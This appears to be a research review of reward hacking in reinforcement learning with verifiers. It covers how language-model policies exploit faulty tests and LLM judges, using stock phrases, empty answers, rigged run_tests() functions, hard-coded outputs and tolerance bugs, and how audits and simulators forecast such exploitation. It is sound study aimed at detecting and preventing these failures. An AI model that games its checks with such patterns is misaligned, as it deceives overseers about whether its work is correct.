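Whether an error can be exploited depends on the policy as much as on the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the bug that destroyed the other two models had no effect on it. But it was more vulnerable to numeric tolerances. It collapsed at nearly every tolerance tested, perhaps because it could already produce near misses. The only exception was one part in 10,000, the tolerance of the answer checker in Xin's audit, where it plateaued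 instead.

### A tighter tolerance and a worse model

Suppose the right answer is 100. A verifier with a symmetric 10% tolerance accepts anything from 90 to 110, while a one-sided version accepts only 100 to 110. Neither rejects correct answers, but the one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong ones. It therefore has a lower ρ+ and a higher J, and anyone choosing by error rates would prefer it.

Egashira and colleagues trained models with symmetric and one-sided tolerances. The one-sided tolerance gave worse results whether the accepted interval lay above or below the truth. The difference was largest for OLMo, where the symmetric tolerance led to a plateau and a one-sided one could cause collapse. In all cases ρ+ rose to nearly 100% during training, so the lower starting value gave no lasting protection.

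The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance trains the policy to overestimate or underestimate. In their example, the correct answer is 100, and a policy whose answers scatter evenly around its target does best by aiming for 100 under the symmetric rule and 105 under the one-sided rule. The symmetric rule accepts more wrong answers, but its accepted range is centred on the right one. This is probably the clearest evidence that ρ+ and J can rank two verifiers in the wrong order, because the comparison involves no unusual words or formats, only a smaller set of accepted errors.

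### Errors that recur across prompts

The result can also depend on how many prompts share an error, even at a fixed error rate. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible responses, so they could calculate the exact probability of each one. The verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer per problem. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others several or all of the problems shared one.

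Before training, the false discovery rate averaged about 12.8% across problems. Training reduced it to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer, but raised it to 16.0% when all problems shared the same one. Accuracy was 97.4% with different wrong answers and 84.0% with a shared one.

A policy can exploit an error more easily when every prompt rewards it, because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. When one problem accepts the answer "11", for example, the update tends to make "11" more likely on other problems too, and a problem that rejects "11" has the opposite effect. Updates from all the other prompts therefore counteract an error that only one prompt rewards. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, it made almost no difference whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

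The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, so a shared error didn't reliably spread at that learning rate. At three times that rate, it spread in all ten runs. Very high learning rates amplified even errors confined to a single problem. Sharing an error across problems consistently made it worse, and the size of the update helped determine whether it grew in absolute terms.

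Li and colleagues compared verifier patches that removed equal numbers of errors, and the accuracy of the trained models differed by up to 38 points. They recommend first fixing the verifier's errors on wrong answers that the policy already gives on many prompts. Their network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the result may not hold for language models, but a judge that approves a stock phrase on every prompt makes the same kind of widely shared error.

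### Avoidable false negatives and occasional perfect rewards

A policy can gain from false negatives only by avoiding them, which usually does much less harm. In Egashira and colleagues' most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so ρ− began close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify the text. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than in the other runs.

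Avoiding a false negative can still reduce performance. When the verifier rejected correct answers that *lacked* the LaTeX marker, OLMo finished at 84.6%, compared with 93.5% for clean training. The policy can't avoid a trigger that is in the prompt. If the verifier rejects every answer in one subject, for example, the policy gets no learning signal in that subject.

Errors can also interact. One experiment combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" bug and rejected any response that triggered both. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", with only a delay, while OLMo collapsed.

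Egashira and colleagues then replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some steps. For the errors that had caused plateaus, doing this on one step in ten was enough to turn most of the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, training still collapsed with one perfect step in ten, and preventing the collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step.

The policies usually kept using the trigger, and ρ+ still rose to 100%, but they learned to combine the trigger with correct working. On steps with the faulty verifier, every response passed, so the policy learned only from steps with the perfect verifier. A policy can therefore keep fully exploiting the faulty verifier while its accuracy improves, so a ρ+ near 100% doesn't by itself show that the policy is getting worse.

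### Searching for an accepted wrong solution

Egashira and colleagues knew the triggers because they had planted them. With a real verifier, one way to look for an exploit is to ask a capable model to find one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which a project's own tests decide whether a fix is acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write incorrect fixes that would pass the tests. If its first attempt failed, it tried again in two further rounds, using logs of the earlier failures.

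| Search | Tasks with an accepted wrong fix | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | 9 of 49 | 18.4% | 10% to 31% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three rounds | 14 of 49 | 28.6% | 18% to 42% |
| R2E-Gym, one attempt | 4 of 16 | 25.0% | 10% to 50% |

R2E-Gym is a collection of coding tasks for training. It looks slightly worse than SWE-bench Verified at one attempt, but the samples are far too small to tell whether the difference is real. The 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks also came from only two of that benchmark's twelve software projects.

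These percentages count tasks, not responses, so they are not false-positive rates. A test suite that accepts one wrong program in a million counts the same as one that accepts half of them, if the search finds an example. The share after three rounds is a lower bound on the share of tasks where an exploit exists, because a longer search could find more. This assumes that the accepted fixes really are wrong, since running the tests shows only that they pass. The number of attempts gives some indication of how easy an exploit is to find, which Ray's query counts were also meant to do.

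However, how easy an exploit is to find depends on the model and how it searches. Rajan's search used a strong model that knew it was looking for an exploit and could read why its attempts had failed. A policy in training receives only a reward, but it may get many more attempts. If it writes an accepted wrong program once in 1,000 rollouts, a group of 16 will contain at least one about 1.6% of the time. Over ten visits to the task, the chance is about 15%. Because GRPO magnifies rare rewards, even one such program can have a large effect on the next update.

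Rajan also checked whether weak tests mattered for existing models. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, success rates were 25.6 points higher on the 14 exploitable tasks than on the other 35. Adjusting for how difficult people had rated the tasks cut the gap to 14.1 points. Rajan takes the remaining gap as evidence that models submit wrong fixes that pass. It may be, but since the ratings explained so much of the original gap, the exploitable tasks could also be easier in ways the ratings miss. The interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points for the adjusted gap is also too narrow, because all the submissions were evaluated on the same 49 tasks.

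### Measuring the reward for a shortcut

A different approach measures how much reward a policy gains by using an exploit. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separated them. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier checked only whether the answer put each train in the right group, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

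To detect such lists, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. The renamed task is logically equivalent to the original, so the rule about red cars still works, but a list of old names fails. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 184 and found a real rule on about 3%. GPT-5 took a shortcut on one task and solved half of them. If an answer counts as correct only when it passes the second check, the verifier's false positive rate ρ+ was about 76% for GPT-5 nano and 0.8% for GPT-5. This is an extreme case of an error rate measured on one model not applying to another.

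More reasoning also went with more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest effort setting, 32 at medium and over 80 at high. Helff and colleagues argue that only models trained by RLVR take shortcuts, since none of the other models they tested took any. The evidence for a general link between RLVR and shortcuts is weaker than this suggests, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open OLMo 3 models trained by RLVR took no shortcuts either. A successor to one of them, trained by RLVR for longer, took 13.

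To test the cause directly, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the check on renamed tasks. In the first run, the two checks gave similar rewards until about step 250. After that, the original verifier's reward kept rising while the other check's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

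That gap measures the reward the policy earns from shortcuts the second check can detect, so it depends on whether exploits exist, whether the policy has found them and how often it uses them. It can miss shortcuts that also pass the second check. For example, a policy could describe each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of its cars instead of its name, and this list would still pass after the renaming. A gap near zero before training is also weak evidence that the policy won't exploit the verifier later, because this run had almost no gap for its first 250 steps.

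### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues found a case in which improving a judge's accuracy made it easier to exploit. They took a small reasoning model that reviewed a rule-based checker's rejections and trained a copy of it for verification. On fixed data, the trained copy was better than the original at recognising correct answers and avoiding false acceptances.

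The researchers used each version to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, with GPT-4o grading 1,000 responses at each checkpoint as an approximate oracle. With the untrained judge, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades, and the best average score on six benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the checker alone. With the trained judge, the reward rose sharply at around step 450 while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy eventually collapsed. The best score before that was 55.6. Some judges approve answers with no content, and policies have learned to produce them.

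Huang and colleagues also ran constructed attacks on many judges and trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The attack figures below are averages over six kinds of attack.

| Judge | Precision on fixed data | Recall on fixed data | Attacks that succeeded | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 18% | no |
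| The same model, trained to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 22% | yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | no |

Accuracy on fixed data doesn't predict which judge the policy would exploit, since the judge it exploited ranks in the middle in accuracy. Fixed data consists of ordinary responses, and a judge can become more accurate on those while staying or becoming easy to fool with responses that nobody has yet had a reason to write.

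xVerify-3B is by far the safest judge under the attacks, but the first two judges differ little. The attacks show that exploits exist for both, but not that a policy will find them. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the untrained judge. If so, a stronger policy or a longer run might have exploited it. A forecast therefore has to account for both how often the policy writes each kind of response and how often the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines these two rates in predictions recorded before training.

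## Predicting whether a training run will learn a verifier bug

A policy learns a verifier bug in three steps. It writes a wrong response of the kind the bug lets through (production), the verifier accepts that response (acceptance), and the update makes similar responses more common (reinforcement). If any step doesn't happen, the policy won't learn the bug, however bad it looks in an audit.

Suppose the policy writes a certain wrong pattern in a share p of its rollouts and the verifier accepts the pattern with probability f. A training step with N rollouts then rewards the pattern this many times on average:

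rewards per step = N · p · f

The formula includes production (p) and acceptance (f) but not reinforcement, which is how far each reward moves the policy. That depends on the other rollouts in the group, the learning rate, and whether updates on other prompts push the policy in the same direction.

| Measurement before training | Production | Acceptance | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed wrong answers, fuzzing | no | yes | no |
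| A capable model's search for an accepted wrong answer | for that model only | yes | no |
| Flip rate of a judge | no | how consistently a pattern passes | no |
| Exploit candidates among the policy's own responses | yes | yes, if the reference is right | no |
| False-positive rate on the policy's own responses | yes | yes | no |
| Conditional advantage of a trigger | no | no | partly |
| Trial training runs | yes | yes | yes |

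The false-positive rate on the policy's own responses, ρ+, reflects both how often the policy produces each wrong pattern (p) and how often the verifier accepts it (f), but it sums p·f over all wrong patterns. A ρ+ of 5% could therefore come from one stock phrase or from fifty unrelated mistakes, and only a breakdown by pattern would show which.

For reinforcement, a useful starting point is a case in which training only filters. Li and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At the ideal end point of such training:

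final probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. All accepted responses to a prompt have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and writes an accepted wrong answer 2% of the time. If the penalty is very weak, training removes nearly all the rejected responses, leaving about 83% right answers and 17% wrong ones. The wrong answer is now about eight times as common, but it still makes up one in six accepted responses. Researchers could therefore fairly disagree about whether the bug grew, depending on whether they measure its share of all responses or of accepted ones. Real training takes finite steps with shared parameters, so it can depart from this result in either direction.

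### Identical training on weak and stronger tests

Zhang tested how MBPP's weak tests affect a policy trained on them. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and the thresholds for judging them before collecting the data. One set of runs was rewarded using MBPP's original tests (the leaky suite) and the other using the much larger set of extra tests (the hardened suite). Both sets used the same 250 training tasks, random seeds and amount of training. Each had five GRPO runs of 400 steps, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model. Zhang then repeated the whole design with small DeepSeek and Llama models.

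A reward counts as false here if the program passes the original tests but fails the extra ones, although only about half of the programs Zhang reviewed were actually wrong.

Zhang audited each task by sampling 16 programs from the untrained model and recording what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. In an analysis registered in advance, this share predicted well where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks. On the 77 tasks where the audit had found a leak, 45.9% of rewards were false, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

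The correlation doesn't show that an audit can predict reinforcement. The audit measured the same share on the same tasks that the training runs later used, so the correlation would have been high even if the policy had learned nothing. It is good evidence that production and acceptance changed little.

The audit was also weak on hard tasks. If only four of the 16 samples pass the original tests and none of the four fails the extra ones, the true share of false passes could still be as high as 60%. In each model family, one task had no measured leak, but most of the rewards on it were later false. No more than four samples had passed on each of these tasks.

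The main registered question was whether training on leaky tests reduces ability on new tasks. Zhang scored both sets of runs on 292 held-out tasks, using the extra tests for both. The models trained on the hardened suite scored 0.20 points higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had registered as acceptable. The bound was also within the margin for the other two families, though not for Llama on the MBPP tasks alone.

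Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark, or about 2 points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. Gupta and Joshi describe held-out accuracy as "unaffected", which is slightly stronger than the bound allows.

Zhang also registered a test of whether false rewards grow. Over 400 steps, their share of all rewards was nearly flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. New 800-step runs with DeepSeek and Llama, three per suite for each model, showed no growth either. In these runs, the share of groups in which every accepted program earned a false reward had an estimated trend of about −0.01 percentage points per 100 steps in both model families. The DeepSeek runs could reliably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama evidence is much weaker, because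 those runs would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time.

Zhang labels the remaining findings exploratory because their analysis came after the data. The table keeps the two kinds apart.

| Finding | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and false rewards | confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false rewards on flagged tasks, in points | confirmatory | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
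| False rewards that paid for a wrong program | exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Groups with an accepted program in which every accepted program earned a false reward | exploratory | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Held-out loss from leaky training on flagged tasks, in points | exploratory | 1.60 | −1.39 | positive but very uncertain |

In Zhang's exploratory accounting, Qwen earned 8.37 points more training reward from the leaky suite than from the hardened one. The held-out gap was only 0.20 points, so nearly all of the extra reward reflects easier tests rather than greater ability. The loss on flagged held-out tasks in the Qwen runs reversed in the DeepSeek runs, so this apparent warning sign is probably not a reliable effect.

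Zhang's explanation, also exploratory, is that training selected mistakes the models already made. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang kept only the untrained models' samples that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. On 9 of 11 persistently leaky tasks, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these samples as it was after training. On the task that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single one.

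A simpler explanation for the lack of growth may be that the policy saw each task only a few times. Zhang's published counts imply 6,400 rollouts per run, or two groups of eight at each step. With 250 tasks, a 400-step run visited each task about three times and an 800-step run about six times, so a wrong program that earns reward on only one task had very few chances to earn it again. The result is therefore good evidence about whether leaky tests spread wrong programs across tasks, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a policy sees the same leaky task fifty times.

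### Forecasts from production and acceptance

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* calls N·p·f a pattern's exposure and predicts that a policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. The researchers studied 14 kinds of empty answer to maths problems, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They measured f by submitting each pattern to the judge as an answer to 471 problems and counting the acceptances, and p by sampling 4,000 responses from the starting policy. N was 256.

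The base policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so p was at first far too low for a test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with responses showing the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's share didn't depend on how often judges accept it. The fine-tuning artificially increased how often the policy triggered the judges' naturally occurring flaws.

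The 36 main runs each lasted 300 GRPO steps, with the judge as the only reward. Twenty-four runs paired each of four judges with each of the three starting policies, on easy and on hard problems. Nine more runs used three new judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without added patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted responses with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations, which happened in 12 runs.

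They also recorded forecasts for ten more runs. In six, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of examples. The other four repeated earlier runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, as if someone had patched the judge.

| Runs with exploitation | Exposure named the first pattern | Acceptance rate alone | Production rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
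| 6 runs with two added patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The single rates score low in the last two rows partly because the researchers picked cases in which exposure disagreed with at least one of them. The first row is a fairer comparison. In five of its 12 runs, the policy first exploited a pattern that had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate.

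In one of the two-pattern runs, for example, the policy claimed in 2.13% of responses that its advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted 61% of these claims, so exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewards per step. The judge accepted 90% of claims that certain theorems prove the answer, but the policy made them in only 0.59% of responses, so their exposure was about 1.4. The forecast was that the policy would exploit the claim about algorithms first, around step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153. It did so at step 60.

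Exposure is better at predicting which pattern a model will exploit first than whether it will exploit any. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation, while exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 seeded runs on hard problems that had a pattern above that threshold. However, the researchers chose the threshold after seeing some of these runs, and on easy problems, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never led to exploitation.

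Reinforcement explains the difference. On hard problems the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses early in training, so an accepted empty answer was often the only rewarded response in its group and had a large advantage. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was about 2.6 times smaller. The researchers also tried a score that takes this into account:

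p · (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. On hard problems, where q = 0.22, a pattern with f = 0.61 passes much more often than the average response, so its score is positive. When q = 0.64, the pattern passes less often than average, so its score is slightly negative and GRPO tends to make it rarer even though it still earns rewards. One blocked-pattern forecast failed for a similar reason. The judge accepted 30% of responses with the predicted pattern and 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the pattern gave almost no advantage.

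The forecasts cover only the first exploited pattern. In three of the six runs with two added patterns, the other pattern later took over, even though its exposure before training had been only 0.9 to 1.5. By then the first pattern filled most groups, and a pattern that the judge accepted more often could outscore it. A forecast of the final policy would need to account for competition between patterns.

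Policies without added patterns give the most direct evidence that it matters whether a policy produces the exploit patterns. Huang and colleagues' trained judge accepts a lone opening brace on 63% of problems. When the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against this judge, only 5 of 76,800 rollouts contained any of the 14 patterns, and the policy exploited none of them. The main runs used a different vulnerable judge, and exploitation appeared in none of the three control runs but in all three matching runs with added patterns. However, Huang and colleagues' larger policy exploited their trained judge at around step 450, so a judge that one policy doesn't exploit may still be exploited by another.

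### When an audit finds nothing

Dangerous patterns will mostly be rare before training, and an auditor may never see them. If a pattern is absent from 1,000 samples, its rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each (76,800 in total) would produce the pattern about 230 times, even if training never made it more common. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand, so if the judge accepts the pattern every time, the number of rewards could come very close to that range.

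| Samples without a case | Highest plausible rate | Cases in 76,800 rollouts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 230 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 58 |
| 76,800 | 0.0039% | 3 |
| 230,400 | 0.0013% | 1 |

In general, if a pattern is absent from n samples and the run has M rollouts, the policy could still write it up to about 3M/n times at its starting rate. To bring that below one, the auditor needs three times as many samples as the run itself has rollouts. If the samples cluster by prompt, even more are necessary. (These are upper limits, of course, and the true rate may be zero.)

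Rare patterns can also become more common during training. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word. The company reports results after up to 100 steps of 128 rollouts each.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
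|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would have appeared in one story every five steps. An audit of 1,000 samples has about a 20% chance of missing a word that rare. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to be learned, and that rare hacks just take longer. The data support this for words the model sometimes writes, but can't support it for patterns far rarer than 0.16%. For those, the unmodified policy in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* is the better guide.

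The frequencies are rough estimates. All are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 samples, in which "Tuesday" appeared once. The 95% Wilson interval for its frequency would then run from about 0.03% to 0.9%. The experiment also made the hack easier to learn, because every rollout answered the same prompt and every use of the word earned the bonus.

Drawing hundreds of thousands of samples takes a lot of compute, so *reward hacking indicators*, from the non-profit EleutherAI, tested a shortcut called importance sampling. The method starts the model's reasoning with text that makes an exploit likely, measures how often an exploit follows, and scales the result down according to how unlikely the model is to write that text by itself. If the method worked, an estimated rate far below one exploit per run would be reassuring, but the early estimates were too low by a factor of several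 hundred to 100,000. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 3 in a billion, while plain sampling found about 3 in 10,000.

The added text was about deliberately exploiting the tests. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code, and the method missed them, so its estimates can't yet replace a large sample. The trend in the estimates still separated the kinds of exploit that later became common from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 1.00 on 16 cases. But most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, which made the two groups easier to separate, and EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

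### Predicting onset from the training recipe

Even an exact measurement of how often a policy exploits a bug before training doesn't show how strongly training will reinforce the exploit, which can depend heavily on the training recipe. Prime Intellect also rewarded the word "silver" in short texts that had to meet several writing rules. In one run, the policy earned the ordinary reward only if it satisfied every rule at once, which it almost never did, and half of its texts contained "silver" after 38 steps. When it earned partial credit for seven attainable rules, "silver" took 77 steps to reach half of the texts. Training pushes a policy towards the hack less strongly when the policy can still earn more reward by doing the task.

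Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the recipe more systematically in *SimHack*. They recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, most of which had the same loophole. The prompt refers to a function called run_tests() that will evaluate the solution, but doesn't provide the function. If the policy writes its own run_tests(), the environment runs it, so the policy can earn full reward by writing a test that always passes.

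Onset is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. A rollout with a rigged test counts even if its solution is correct, so onset is not exactly the step at which half of the rewards become false.

The initial hacking rate turned out to be a poor guide to onset. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach it than policies that hacked less. A single starting policy could also reach onset at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, brought onset forward compared with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems then arrive together late in training, when few correct solutions are available to compete with the hack. More rollouts per problem also brought onset forward, probably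 because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack. (Some of that effect may simply be that each step then contains more rollouts.)

Their simulator replaces the language model with three probabilities for each problem: that of a correct solution, a hack, or anything else. It first estimates these by sampling from the starting policy. At each step, it takes the next batch of problems in the recipe's order and samples outcomes from their probabilities. It then scores the outcomes relative to their group, as GRPO does, and uses the scores to adjust the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch. Fitting the simulator to real runs determines how much a hack on one problem raises the probability of hacks on others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of onset times for hacking.

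Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and tested it on eight recipes for a model with 4 billion. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten real runs in half, using one half to measure the true onset and the other to predict it, as a comparison for the simulator.

| Predictor | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
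| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator predicted onset more accurately than five real runs of the same recipe, but this comparison makes the real runs look worse than they are. Onset varies a lot between runs, and the two halves of a set of ten tend to err in opposite directions. A predictor that knew the centre of all ten runs would have an error of about 12%, roughly half of 23.5%. The simulator is therefore about as accurate as this test can show.

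Both predictors had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues assign the last training step to all such runs. Leaving this recipe out raises the errors to 12.9% and 26.9%. The two predictors were nearly equal on a cautious estimate, how early the fastest fifth of runs reach onset.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to help choose an order for the problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, simulated them and trained on the four that looked best. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. They report no real runs for the orders they rejected after simulation, so the result doesn't show how much of the delay came from selecting with the simulator and how much from the designs themselves.

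The method requires someone to know the loophole already. The simulator learns from reference runs on the same pool of problems, in which a smaller policy has found the exploit and a detector has labelled it. It can't predict exploitation of a bug that the smaller policy never found in those runs. The sampling also takes a lot of compute. The initial estimates used 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 problems, about a million in total, while an average training run in the dataset had about 60,000. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves compute mainly when there are many recipes to compare.

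### Why the results differ

These experiments appear to conflict. Weak tests had no detectable effect on what Zhang's models learned, while a word that initially appeared in one of 640 stories was in nearly all stories within 100 steps.

| Experiment | Policy size and rollouts per run | Flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters; 6,400 or 12,800 | different wrong programs, each accepted on one task | false share of rewards didn't grow |
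| *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, unmodified policy | 1.5 billion; 76,800 | widely accepted phrases that the policy almost never writes | no exploitation |
| *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, seeded policy | 1.5 billion; 76,800 | the same phrases, now more common | exploitation in 12 of 33 main runs |
| Deng and colleagues | 0.6 and 4 billion; about 60,000 on average | one trick that works on every problem | half of rollouts under most recipes |
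| Prime Intellect | 1 billion; 12,800 | one word, rewarded every time | nearly half of stories or more |

The type of flaw probably explains the most. Each wrong program in Zhang's experiment earned reward on only one task, while a rigged test or a stock phrase earns it on every prompt. Li and colleagues hypothesize this explanation based on their multiplication experiments, but nobody has measured how widely the policies in these other studies share their errors across prompts. Their small network also tended to unlearn errors confined to one prompt, whereas the false rewards in Zhang's experiment mostly held steady. Three visits per task may have been too few to learn or unlearn the errors.

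A second loophole that Deng and colleagues describe offers some support. The policy could pass by satisfying only the example tests in the prompt. Among the rollouts that did so, ordinary wrong programs were at first much more common than programs that hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding came to dominate. We would expect this if hard-coding passes the tests on most problems, while an honest mistake passes them on only one.

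The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Zhang measured false rewards as a share of all rewards. Pure filtering keeps this share constant on each prompt, but the overall share can drift as some prompts come to supply more of the rewards. Li and colleagues estimated this drift at 5.7 percentage points for their multiplication problems. Deng and colleagues and Prime Intellect measured false rewards as a share of all responses, which rises under pure filtering whenever a policy starts out failing most of the time. There is a hint of this in Zhang's longer Llama runs, where by one estimate false rewards rose as a share of all responses but not as a share of rewards.

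The initial share of false rewards may also matter. Moya and colleagues simulated idealised training in which the verifier initially accepts two thirds of responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, acceptance and correctness rose together throughout, but when 50% were wrong, correctness fell as acceptance rose. In Zhang's Qwen runs, confirmed errors made up only about 7% of rewards overall, though the share was much higher on the leakiest tasks.

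Policies also differ in how readily they learn exploits, and size alone doesn't explain the differences. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 known kinds of exploit. In reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new problems much more readily than the Qwen models did. An audit of the verifier could not have predicted this difference, because it would have given the same result for both model families.

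Chance strongly affects whether a run learns a verifier bug, even when the policy, verifier and recipe are fixed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed on maths problems, mostly into empty answers, and another in which 2 of 8 runs learned to overwrite the tests. A forecast for a single run should therefore be a probability. If a recipe leads to collapse in half of its runs, two trial runs will both avoid collapse a quarter of the time.

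## Measuring the verifier while training runs

A forecast of what a run will learn can only give probabilities, so whoever runs the training also needs to check the verifier as the policy changes. An error rate measured before training is an average over the responses the policy wrote at that time, so it goes out of date as training changes those responses, even if the verifier stays the same.

The false-positive rate can rise even if training only filters the policy's responses. Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, and a deterministic verifier accepts every correct response and a tenth of the wrong ones. Training then makes every accepted response more common by the same factor.

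| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 8% |
| Wrong and rejected | 45% | 12% |
| False-positive rate, ρ+ | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 9.1% | 9.1% |

ρ+ quadruples because training removes the wrong responses that the verifier catches and keeps the ones it misses. The accepted errors have gained nothing on the correct responses, though, so a rise in ρ+ is weak evidence of exploitation. The false discovery rate is a better quantity to follow, because on any one prompt it rises only if accepted errors grow faster than accepted correct responses.

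### Stronger policies make less obvious mistakes

A policy's mistakes can also become harder to spot as it improves. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing reference answers. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its ρ+ was 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so different problems can't explain the gap.

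Weak models' wrong solutions often contained surface errors such as self-contradictions. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The judges' acceptance rate for correct solutions changed much less, rising slightly with the strength of the model that wrote them.

Suppose the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%, and the judge accepts every correct solution. The false discovery rate falls from 24% to 17% because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but J drops from 0.68 to 0.17. A larger share of the rewards goes to correct solutions, even though the judge has become much worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

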